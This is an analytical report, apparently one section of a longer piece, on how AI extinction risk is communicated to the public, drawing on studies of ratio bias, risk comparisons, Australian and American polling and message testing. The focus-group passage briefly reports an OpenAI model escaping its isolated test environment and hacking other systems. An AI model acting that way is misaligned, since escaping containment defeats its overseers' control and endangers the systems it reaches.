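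Morris proposed testing whether forecasters can compare tiny probabilities. Skilled forecasters with a financial incentive would make a series of judgements, and researchers would check those judgements for contradictions. The forecasters would also estimate the chances of rare events in simulated worlds, where researchers can work out the right answer. Another proposal was to borrow a method from the study of perception and have people judge only whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning. Pinsent suggested that people first choose a range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then pick a number within it.

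By 2024 Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment for the institute on forecasts of low and medium probabilities. Karger said that some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others, but that the team had forecasts from only a few hundred people and did not know whether the result would hold. Researchers can look up the answers to questions about bee stings and falling fridges, so they can at least learn which format works best for ordinary rare events. Karger hoped to move from there to harder questions, such as the chance that a random person will be killed by lightning in fifty years. Past records still help with that question, though less than with the same question about this year.

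The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters and experts on 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds that the two groups did about equally well. These short-term results do not show which group's small probability of extinction to trust, though the two estimates differed eightfold.

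### How people react to ratios

In most psychological research on number formats, researchers instead state a risk and record how worrying it seems or what people do about it. Participants in these studies are more like someone who reads Hubinger's 10% in a newspaper, and the effects are much smaller than in the institute's surveys.

In a classic experiment, reported in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing* (1994), Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein let people win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean without looking. Participants could draw from a small bowl with 1 red bean in 10 or a large bowl with, for example, 9 in 100. They often chose the large bowl, even though it gave them a 9% chance of winning instead of 10%. Some said they knew the odds were worse but still felt luckier with more red beans to aim for. Psychologists call this *ratio bias*. A common explanation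 is *denominator neglect*, which means focusing on the number of winning beans and giving too little weight to the total number.

Kimihiko Yamagishi found the same pattern with causes of death in *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997). Participants rated the riskiness of eleven causes, each with a death rate given out of either 100 or 10,000. They rated cancer as riskier when they read that it "kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people" than when they read that it "kills 24.14 out of 100 people", although the second rate is nearly twice as high. The other ten causes gave similar results. The decimals may have contributed, since 24.14 people is odd to imagine, but the main lesson is that people can give more weight to a large count than to the total it comes from.

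People don't always neglect the denominator. The students who decided whether to send a water-purifying plane to Rwandan refugees gave too much weight to the size of the camp. People may rely on whichever number is easier to judge, so the jelly bean results alone are not enough to predict whether "830 million out of 8.3 billion" would sound worse than "10 out of 100".

Doctors often say "1 in 200" instead of "5 in 1,000" because it sounds simpler. *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, 2011) found that people thought a medical risk was more likely when they read it as 1 in X than as an equal ratio with larger numbers. This is the opposite of what would happen if people reacted only to the first number. One possible reason is that "1 in 12" suggests a small group, so it is easy to imagine being the one affected.

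Later work confirmed the effect but found that it was smaller. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, ran five new experiments, three of which found no statistically significant difference. When they combined their data with those of Pighin and colleagues, for a total of 1,131 people, the 1-in-X wording raised perceived risk by 0.42 standard deviations (plausible range 0.29 to 0.54). People who were good with numbers were as susceptible to the effect as everyone else.

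This finding points in the same direction as the institute's survey results, but the effect is far too small to explain them. If "1 in 1,000" feels more likely than "0.1%", a person using the "1 in X" format to express a faint possibility will need a larger X for it to feel right. A shift of less than half a standard deviation in how risky something feels might turn 1 in 1,000 into 1 in several thousand, but it would not turn 1 in 50 into 1 in 30 million.

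The 1-in-X format also makes risks harder to compare, because the denominator changes and a larger one means a smaller risk. *Patients' Understanding of Medical Risks* (1999), by David Grimes and Gillian Snively, tested this on 633 women at gynaecology clinics. Of these women, 73% could say which of two risks was larger when they were given as 2.6 and 8.9 per 1,000, but only 56% could when the same risks were given as 1 in 384 and 1 in 112. The LEAP panel's median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. A writer could give these as 1 in 1,250 and 1 in 100, or as 8 and 100 in 10,000. The second pair is easier to compare, though by Yamagishi's results it may also sound more alarming.

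The largest practical difference appeared when Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked clinicians whether to discharge a patient, Mr Jones. Of those who read that patients like him had a 20% probability of committing an act of violence after discharge, 21% refused to discharge him. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit such an act, 41% refused. The researchers found that the percentage made people think of one man who was unlikely to hurt anyone, while the count made them picture the violent patients among the hundred.

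The wording that frightened the clinicians would be false if applied to AI extinction. "Two out of every 100 people will be killed by AI" means that about 166 million people will certainly die and everyone else will survive, whereas a 2% chance of extinction means that probably nobody dies but possibly everybody does. A correct version would have to count futures instead of people, as in "in 2 out of 100 possible futures, AI kills everyone". This accurately states a forecaster's belief, but a reader could easily mistake it for an actual count, and nobody has records of 100 futures as hospitals have records of 100 patients.

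## Comparisons with flying, lightning, pandemics and nuclear war

Few people can picture 100 possible futures, so speakers often compare an unfamiliar danger with a familiar one and leave the audience to judge the difference. In January 2026 an Australian psychologist wrote that AI was at least 4,000 times as risky as flying. The best-known public statement on AI extinction, from 2023, lists it alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Much of the early research on such comparisons concerned chemical plants, whose managers wanted to persuade neighbours that the plants were safe.

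### Which comparisons people resent

*Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988) is a manual that advises plant managers on how to explain a risk figure to the public. The client, an American trade association for chemical manufacturers, was most interested in the tables of risk figures at the back. Sandman later said that he, Covello and Slovic wrote the rest of the manual to soften those tables.

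The manual's chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* sorts comparisons into five ranks, from the best, which give people relevant information, to the worst, which look like an attempt to decide for them which risks they should accept. The last column of the table applies the ranks to AI.

| Rank | Type of comparison | Example from a chemical plant | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
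| 1 | Different estimates of the same risk | The company's figure beside the government's and the Sierra Club's | Superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 beside the experts' 3% |
| 2 | Doing something and not doing it | The risk with and without new emission controls | 21.5% for a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities without further measures, 12% with them |
| 3 | One source and all sources of the same harm | The plant's share of local lung cancer | AI's share of the total risk of a global catastrophe |
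| 4 | Other specific causes of the same harm | The chemical and natural radon, which both cause lung cancer | AI beside pandemics and nuclear war |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | The chemical and driving | AI beside flying or lightning |

The manual's example of a classic mistake is telling a public meeting that a chemical from the local plant is less dangerous than the drive there. The audience takes this to mean that people who drive have lost the right to object to the plant. Drivers choose their risk, know it well and feel in control of it, while the plant's neighbours can do little about its emissions. Comparing the chemical with the natural toxin in peanut butter may be even worse, because hardly anyone thinks of peanut butter as dangerous. The manual still allows such comparisons, since sometimes there is no other way to make a point.

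Flying is a poor match for AI for the same reasons. Passengers choose to fly, and a crash kills a few hundred people at most, whereas nobody could opt out of extinction. However, listeners have less reason to resent the comparison, because most people who compare AI with flying want to alarm their audience, while the plant managers wanted to reassure theirs. People who hear that a factory is safer than driving may feel they are being told to stop complaining, whereas hearing that AI is more dangerous than flying encourages them to complain. Both comparisons have the same logical gap, because the size of a risk doesn't settle whether it is worth taking.

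The ranking was based on experience, and it did badly in its first test. In 1990, Roth, Morgan, Fischhoff and others asked people to judge statements based on the manual, and comparisons of unrelated risks got fairly good ratings. Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, gave reasons not to return to such comparisons yet. The participants had imagined advising a manager who was about to address a worried but peaceful community, and an angry one might have reacted differently. The statement about unrelated risks also came with a disclaimer that it was meant only to put the risk in context, while many real comparisons go on to conclude that the risk is acceptable. Sandman has since conceded, in a note on Covello and colleagues' manual, that research did not support all of its conclusions, but he stands by its advice on the worst comparisons.

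Slovic, Kraus and Covello also ran their own experiment, a mock trial with 117 people recruited through a newspaper advertisement. A company was accused of exposing a school to asbestos. Everyone learned that three years at the school raised a student's lifetime risk of death by 0.23 in a million. Some also saw a table listing risks of 11 in a million for peanut butter, 170 for diet soft drinks and 88,000 for smoking, along with a defence expert's opinion that the asbestos was no cause for concern. Others saw all of that and then a reply from the plaintiff's expert, who argued that people choose to smoke, that children do not choose their school's insulation, and that even a tiny risk is unacceptable if it brings no benefit.

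| Information given | People | Average risk rating (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk figure alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| Comparisons and the defence expert | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| Comparisons, the defence expert and the reply | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons worked only while nobody challenged them. Slovic and colleagues say that the groups were small and the trial was artificial. But opposing experts soon challenge most claims about AI risk, so a comparison's first effect on readers may not last through a public argument.

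### Making small numbers mean something

Without a comparison, jurors rated a risk of 0.23 in a million as nearly moderate, which suggests that the figure meant little to them. Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman studied this problem in *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), using the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. They concluded that people need fairly rich comparisons before they can tell one low probability from another. These comparisons need to include scenarios at different points on the probability scale that call up people's own feelings about risk.

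A single remark about flying does not supply that much context. A list of events ranging in probability from a coin toss to a lightning strike, like the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's public survey, comes closer. But a list that helps people use a scale may also influence which point on it they choose.

In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021), Freeman, Kerr and colleagues looked for the best way to tell people their chance of dying if they caught the virus. They ran interviews and four surveys in Britain in the summer of 2020, with 5,520 survey participants in total. In the interviews, seven out of eight people thought a comparison with seasonal flu was useful and understandable, but five out of six thought the risk of accidental injury was irrelevant. This fits the 1988 ranking better than the 1990 test did, although very few people were asked.

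People in the interviews rarely used numbers unless asked. They described the kind of person who was at high or low risk, so Freeman and colleagues tried using such people as reference points. In one experiment, 700 people rated five risks of death between 0.1% and 20%. Some saw only the number, some also saw the risks for average men aged 85, 75 and under 55, and some also saw a short description of the person whose risk it was.

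Showing the ages reduced one of the format effects described earlier. People who saw only the number rated a risk written as "10 in 1,000" as higher than the same risk written as "1%", and this held at every level of risk. Among those who also saw the ages, the difference was significant only for the 1% risk. In a separate experiment with a visual scale, showing the risks for people of 50, 70 and 85 made a 2% risk seem slightly lower, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but did not change how much it worried people.

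The descriptions had a much stronger effect. For some participants, the researchers deliberately paired each number with the wrong person. These participants rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old man with diabetes and a heart condition as higher than a 20% risk for a healthy 30-year-old man. They may reasonably have decided that the numbers were mistaken. Still, when a probability comes with a vivid description, people may respond to the description instead of the number.

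### How safe Australians want AI to be

Flying can also serve as a standard, as it did in the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), run by Australian researchers. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of the 933 respondents in the 2025 round expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

That percentage is hard to interpret. To "expect" safety can mean to demand it or to predict it, and people who want AI to be like aviation may be thinking of licences, inspections and crash investigations instead of a death rate. People could also ask for the safest standard on offer without giving anything up, unlike in other questions in the survey.

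| Choice | Answer |
|---|---|
| Delay advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% | 80% in favour |
| Delay it by 50 years | A majority in favour |
| Accept a 1% risk of catastrophe to solve climate change and live 20 years longer | Half would not |
| Should the government put managing risks or driving innovation first? | 72% chose managing risks |
| Will the government regulate AI too little or too much? | 74% feared too little, 26% too much |

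The ten-year delay is easy to defend if "catastrophe" means extinction. Cutting the risk by 4.5 percentage points would then save about 370 million lives in expectation. About 62 million people die each year, so the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented only if AI could have prevented more than about 60% of all deaths during those ten years. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, that threshold would fall to about 6%, and someone optimistic about AI and medicine could reasonably oppose the delay. Support for a 50-year delay is more striking, because most respondents over 40 would not live to see the technology arrive.

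Half the respondents refused an offer that looks very good in selfish terms. A 30-year-old with 50 years left would lose half a year of life expectancy from a 1% chance of dying now, and would gain 20 years. People who refused may have doubted that they would get the extra years. They may also have felt that nobody is entitled to gamble with everyone else's life, or that the end of humanity would be worse than their own death.

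The answers about flying and about the bargain are hard to reconcile. The bargain's 1% risk is 300,000 times the 1 in 30 million that Noetel gives as the risk of death on a commercial flight. Although 94% of people said they wanted AI to be as safe as flying, half did not refuse the bargain, so at least 44% of the sample must have given both answers. They may have had everyday AI products in mind for one question and a world-changing technology for the other. Or they may treat the safety of flying as a reasonable default that a large enough benefit can override. In either case, the 94% does not establish a numerical limit that Australians would hold AI to.

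Noetel also uses the survey to argue against the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy and wants AI-specific regulation to be a "last resort". Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to make AI safe, and 83% thought regulation already lagged behind the technology. When asked what stops people using AI, 57% named privacy and 32% named distrust of the companies. About nine in ten said measures such as mandatory safety tests and independent audits would increase their trust.

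Some of these questions offered only two answers, which can make opinion look firmer than it is. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), a survey of 2,010 people by a group that wants stronger safeguards, found that most people preferred a balance between safety and innovation when that was an option, but 69% chose strict rules when they had to pick a side. SARA's 72% and 74% are therefore better evidence of which way Australians lean than of how strongly they hold those views.

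### Where "4,000 times" comes from

Noetel compares the 94% with expert forecasts that the risk from AI is "at least 4,000 times" that of flying, or 30,000 times according to AI experts. Noetel asks readers to imagine boarding a plane in a world where five Boeing Dreamliners crash every day, and says Australians "currently face" that level of risk from AI. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeated the figures a day later.

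The article doesn't show how it calculated the ratios, but the medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament closely reproduce both. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100.

1. A catastrophe kills at least 10% of people, so a 2.13% chance of one means an average loss of 0.213% of humanity. The chance of extinction adds 0.38%, which makes 0.593%.
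2. With 8.3 billion people alive, that is about 49 million expected deaths.
3. Over the 75 years to 2100, it averages about 656,000 deaths a year.
4. Commercial aviation kills about 150 people a year, so the ratio is about 4,400.

The tournament's experts gave 12% and 3%, and the same steps produce a ratio of about 31,000. The sum counts extinction twice, since every extinction is also a catastrophe, but correcting this only lowers the ratios to about 4,100 and 29,000. The plane comparison also holds, since 4,000 times 150 deaths is 600,000 a year, or about 1,640 a day, enough to fill five large Dreamliners.

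The aviation figure is reasonable for a typical year, but annual deaths vary a great deal. AIN's *ICAO Flags Safety Risks as Traffic Sets Record* (2025) reports 72 deaths on scheduled commercial flights in 2023 and 296 in 2024. Dividing by those death counts instead of 150 would give ratios of about 9,100 and 2,200.

Noetel is right about the main point. Even the superforecasters, the least worried group in the tournament, gave forecasts that imply far more expected deaths than any regulator would allow an airline. The calculation is also cautious in that it leaves out future generations and assumes that a catastrophe kills only the minimum 10%. But Noetel wrongly credits the whole range of estimates, from 2% to 12%, to people with proven forecasting records. The superforecasters, who had such records, gave the 2%, while the 12% came from subject specialists.

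The word "currently" is a bigger problem, because the calculation spreads the risk evenly over 75 years, and the forecasters thought the risk before 2030 was much lower than an even spread implies. The table repeats the calculation for the years up to the end of 2030 and adds the LEAP panel's newer forecasts from mid-2026. LEAP's figures cover only catastrophe, so the two LEAP rows are minimums.

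| Forecast | Period | Expected deaths a year | Multiple of aviation's 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | To 2100 | 656,000 | 4,400 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | To 2030 | 11,000 | 76 |
| Experts, 2022 | To 2100 | 4.6 million | 31,000 |
| Experts, 2022 | To 2030 | 570,000 | 3,800 |
| LEAP median expert, slow AI progress, 2026 | To 2030 | At least 146,000 | At least 970 |
| LEAP median expert, rapid AI progress, 2026 | To 2030 | At least 1.8 million | At least 12,000 |

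The forecasts behind the headline imply a present toll of about one Dreamliner every ten days, not five every day. The newer forecasts could justify a figure near 4,000, or three times that, but only for an expert who expects rapid or nearly rapid progress. The MIT panel of 272 experts looked at the next five years, which is the right period for a claim about the present, and Noetel was the corresponding author of its report. But Saeri and colleagues count $100 billion of losses as a catastrophe even if nobody dies, so their percentages can't be converted into death tolls.

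The word "Australians" is also misleading, because the five planes represent deaths worldwide. Australia has about 28 million people, or one in 300 of the world's population. Its share would be about 2,000 deaths a year, or about six Dreamliners.

### Per flight, per year or all at once

The two sides of the ratio have different denominators. The risk of flying is 1 in 30 million per flight, so it rises with the number of flights a person takes and is nearly zero for people who never fly. Extinction caused by AI would kill people whether or not they had ever used AI. The superforecasters' figure implies a risk of about 1 in 13,000 per year for each person alive. That is about 1,200 times the risk from flying for someone who takes two flights a year, but only about 24 times the risk for someone who takes a hundred.

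Choosing a unit for AI that corresponds to a flight would be hard. It could be a conversation with a chatbot, the release of a new model or a year of the whole industry's work, and each would give a different ratio. Price proposed aviation's rate of serious accidents as a rough upper limit for AI, but left open what to count in the AI rate.

The superforecasters' forecast sounds much less alarming when AI is compared with roads instead of flying. HSE put the yearly risk of dying on British roads at 1 in 16,800 around 2000. So "AI is 4,000 times as risky as flying" and "AI is about a third more dangerous than British roads were around 2000" are both fair descriptions of the forecast. Flying is so safe that almost any other danger looks enormous beside it, and an advocate who wanted to play down the same estimate could choose roads.

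Neither comparison reflects the possibility that everyone dies at once. The imagined daily crashes are certain and kill the same number of people each day, while the rest of humanity survives. The superforecasters put the chance of no AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 98%, with a small chance of human extinction. The image of daily crashes is also easy to dismiss, because anyone can see that no such deaths are happening.

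A closer comparison to the forecast puts everyone on Earth aboard a single plane that lands in 2100. The superforecasters' estimates would give a 1 in 47 chance that at least a tenth of the passengers die on the way, including a 1 in 263 chance that they all die. The experts' estimates would be 1 in 8 and 1 in 33. This version uses the actual probabilities, shows that everyone faces the risk together, and needs no figure for aviation deaths. It still doesn't show how the danger changes along the way, and nobody has tested whether people understand it better than the comparison with five crashes.

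### "Alongside" pandemics and nuclear war

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, which read "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement compares how much attention these risks deserve without giving a probability or a date, so people who disagreed about the odds could all sign it.

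Pandemics and nuclear war are better comparisons for the risk of human extinction from AI than flying is. Like AI, they could kill huge numbers of people, whether or not those people had accepted the risk, and governments already have institutions to deal with them. The dangers also look comparable in size, judging by Toby Ord's estimates and the LEAP panel's figures for AI's share of the total risk. However, the evidence for pandemics and nuclear war is stronger, because pandemics have killed millions of people within living memory and nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, while no AI has caused anything similar.

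In a survey of Americans, 59% agreed with the CAIS statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up that asked new respondents whether they agreed and why. About 31% disagreed, and the researchers sorted their reasons into themes.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
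| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many people with other priorities objected directly to the comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Another was not a fan of AI but did not regard it as a serious danger on the scale of pandemics. Such people may still want governments to do something about AI. Some respondents who rejected the word "extinction" also said that AI needed careful monitoring, or that they feared what governments would do with it.

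Rethink Priorities suggests that the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may provoke a backlash, but its data cannot establish this because every respondent saw the same statement. Some people would probably have objected even without the comparison. Many respondents named climate change, which the statement does not mention, and calling anything a global priority invites people to think of others. Among those who disagreed, younger people were more likely than older people to cite other priorities (43% to 28%). To measure the effect of the comparison, researchers would need to show the full statement to a random half of a sample and a version that ends at "global priority" to the other half.

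People may also have disagreed about what "alongside" meant. Rethink Priorities suggests the statement could mean that AI is as important as pandemics and nuclear war, that it belongs to roughly the same class of problem, or just that it should be on the list. Somebody who thinks nuclear war is ten times as dangerous as AI would reject the first reading but could easily accept the last.

Reports of the polling tend to favour the strongest comparison. In *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) wrote that 80% of the public wanted preventing catastrophic risks from AI to be a priority "on par with" pandemics and nuclear war. Their survey question, from an earlier round of SARA, used "alongside" instead. A respondent who would put AI tenth on a list of global priorities could agree with the survey's wording but not the paper's.

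The objection that AI is not a threat yet may be less persuasive now than it was at the time of the survey. One respondent in 2023 thought the danger must be distant because Siri could not reliably take dictation, and AI has improved a lot since then. But many people who gave this answer seemed to think that a danger needs no attention until it exists, and improvements in AI are not a reason to abandon that view. Rethink Priorities suggests explaining why preparations have to start early, which would not require claiming that the danger is close.

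The comparison could also make clear that the subject is mass death and not something like job losses, and Rethink Priorities thinks this benefit might outweigh a backlash. The benefit is smaller for the CAIS statement than for most, because the statement already uses the word "extinction". Mentioning nuclear war would help more in a message that refers only to "serious risks from AI", but it would also do more harm there if readers thought the comparison absurd.

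## From concern to support for regulation and policy

People who worry about AI may not want it regulated, and people who want it regulated may not care enough to vote on the issue. A framing that raises concern therefore changes policy only if the concern leads people to support regulation and governments then respond. Several groups have tested messages about AI with this in mind, comparing emotional tones or comparing extinction with nearer dangers such as job losses, but they did not vary time periods or denominators.

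### Fear and hope

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student tested how 1,200 Americans responded to messages about extinction from AI that appealed to fear, hope or a mixture of the two. All three messages made people think the danger was greater than a control group did, and the fearful one had the largest effect. All three also raised support for regulating AI, but the hopeful message raised it most because it also convinced people that regulation could work. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

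The message that worried people most was not the one that most increased support for regulation. This makes sense if people judge a law partly by whether it would reduce the danger, which they cannot learn from a frightening probability. The Oregon seat-belt experiment did not have this problem because most American motorists already knew that belts worked. Someone who hears Hubinger's "more than 10% within the next decade" has no equally familiar remedy in mind. A pause may need less explaining than a system of inspections, which could be why fear was enough to raise support for a pause.

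The student was reluctant to draw firm advice from a single study. But Republicans already thought AI was riskier than Democrats did and were still less willing to regulate it, which suggests that frightening them further might do little to increase their support for regulation.

### Jobs, children and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press governments for rules on AI, tested which dangers would move people to act. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages at random, and the respondent picked the one most likely and the one least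 likely to make them do something, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and their highest rank was fourth of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

The method, called *maximum difference scaling*, ranks messages well because people cannot rate everything highly, but it cannot show whether a message works. Respondents had to name a weakest message in every set of four, so one theme had to finish last even if all 18 messages would have led people to act. In the Oxford experiment, which had a control group, warnings about extinction raised support for regulation. Both results can be true if warnings about extinction persuade people somewhat and warnings about jobs persuade them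 more.

The theme scores also depend on a few individual messages. One mental-health message, written as a patient's story about an AI therapist, scored so low that it pulled down its theme's average. The other two averaged about zero, meaning that people chose them as best and worst about equally often. Another three sentences about extinction might also have scored better, although Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme matters more than the style.

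They are campaigners who think the danger of extinction is real and want rules against it. They argue that public concern about everyday harms is the best way to get those rules. They give psychological reasons, such as people's reluctance to think about their own death and their difficulty in relating to events outside their experience. They present the test as confirming the argument, but admit that no experiment has shown that these mechanisms affect people's reactions to AI.

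Their own focus groups complicate the case for campaigning on jobs. Participants cared a lot about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. So a message about jobs could top the ranking and still produce few letters to Congress.

Trippenbach and colleagues' argument also depends on rules against everyday harms helping with catastrophic ones. They suggest that public anger over teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could later cover more dangerous systems. They concede that it could also stop at age limits on chatbots, which would do nothing about a loss of human control. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became environmental policy, but say that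 the comparison is not a prediction.

Later focus groups suggest that a campaign can address both current harms and future catastrophe. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) covers sessions held in July and August 2026 with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they reacted to each part of a message. The account that won support for safety rules in all four groups began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moved to emerging problems, including an OpenAI model that escaped its isolated test environment and hacked others, and finally to future catastrophe.

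This fits the Seismic result, because listeners arrived at the idea of catastrophe from events that had already happened. But focus groups are small and cannot measure how much of the effect came from the order of the topics. The escape also happened after the Seismic test. In October 2025 an AI acting against its makers was still mostly hypothetical, so a message about extinction might do better if Trippenbach and colleagues repeated their test now.

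### Do extinction warnings crowd out other concerns?

Some critics object that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, from the University of Zurich, summarises the results of three online experiments in which the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. One group read headlines warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, another read headlines about harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation or treating people unfairly, and a third read headlines about AI's benefits.

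The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it but no less concerned about present harms. Overall, participants remained much more worried about biased decisions and lost jobs than about the end of humanity. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people can take both kinds of danger seriously.

That answers the objection as far as readers are concerned, but not Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint that companies use talk of extinction to escape ordinary safety rules. A legislature has limited time, and lobbyists could persuade it to debate superintelligence instead of software used in hiring, even if voters worried about both.

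### Who wants stricter rules

Surveys can show whether people who worry about AI also want it regulated. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose between them. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.

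People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. That gap was about four times as large as the gaps on the other two choices. It was wider among people who thought AI was risky, found its effects unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally. Left or right political views made no difference. People who saw AI as a high risk were also more likely to say it needed regulation.

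This is the best evidence that concern and support for rules go together, but it doesn't show that raising one would raise the other. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the proposals, so they can say how changing the rules affects support, but they did not vary how risky AI seemed. Someone who distrusts new technology in general might both see AI as dangerous and want it controlled, and a more alarming statistic might not change either view.

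People may be concerned about a disaster because they think it is likely or because they think it would be terrible. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 American voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and the impact of 18 dangers separately. Both groups thought existential dangers, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than economic or ethical ones but would do much more damage. The voters rated the dangers as more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and more of them wanted to slow or pause AI development. If voters want slower development mainly because the worst outcome is so bad, restating its probability as a yearly or ten-year figure may not change their minds much.

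### After the September warnings

Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply on 8 September 2026 put extinction on the front pages for weeks, and pollsters soon began asking about it. Public First ran the first large poll for Politico, and its results are reported in the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of the month. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

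| Poll of American adults, 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% |
| Public First, 13–15 September | Whether to pause AI development | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned or not at all 25% |
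| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | What AI companies should do | Stop until someone can evaluate safety 30%, slow down 47% |
| AP-NORC, 8 October | Speed of AI development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| AP-NORC, 8 October | Government ensuring that AI stays under human control | Extremely or very important, about 80% |

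None of the questions about destruction or survival gave a date or a probability. "Almost certain" is especially hard to interpret because Public First asked whether AI *could* destroy humanity, and someone can be almost certain that this is possible without expecting it to happen.

Many people support rules without fearing extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 86% wanted independent safety standards, so at least 13% of adults wanted the standards without being concerned about survival. More people were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%), and safety standards could help with either. The question about standards also mentioned a drawback, which makes the 86% more convincing than if it had mentioned none. But the wording, "even if it slows down AI development", was vague. The Australians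 who chose between a lower risk and a ten-year delay faced a more definite trade-off.

Support is already so high that a more alarming way of stating the risk could not raise it much. Opinion on stronger measures, such as a pause, has more room to change. At least 15% of the adults in Public First's sample saw a moderate or greater risk that AI could destroy humanity but did not choose a pause.

Support for a pause also depends heavily on the options a poll offers. Public First offered a choice between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing for the benefits, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as well as stopping, and only 30% chose to stop. The two pollsters described the pause differently, so the options may not explain the whole gap. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop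 it. Advocates and opponents of a pause could each cite an accurate figure that supports their side.

Political party made more difference to support for a pause than to perceived risk. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk and 58% supported a pause. Among Donald Trump's voters, the figures were 60% and 44%.

Trust in the speaker may also matter. In the Oxford experiment, people's view of the danger depended on whether they found the message credible and how much it frightened them. About half of Public First's respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may find a warning more believable when it seems to go against the speaker's interests.

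### Did the warnings change opinion?

September 2026 can serve as a natural experiment only where a pollster asked the same question before and after the resignation. Quinnipiac did this when it asked whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 44% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025), 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September. The rise came before the resignation, and the warnings had no visible effect on this answer.

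Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) called the earlier rise from 44% to 55% "an 11% increase". The share rose by 11 percentage points, or 25%. A reader who took the 11% literally would think it had risen only to 49%.

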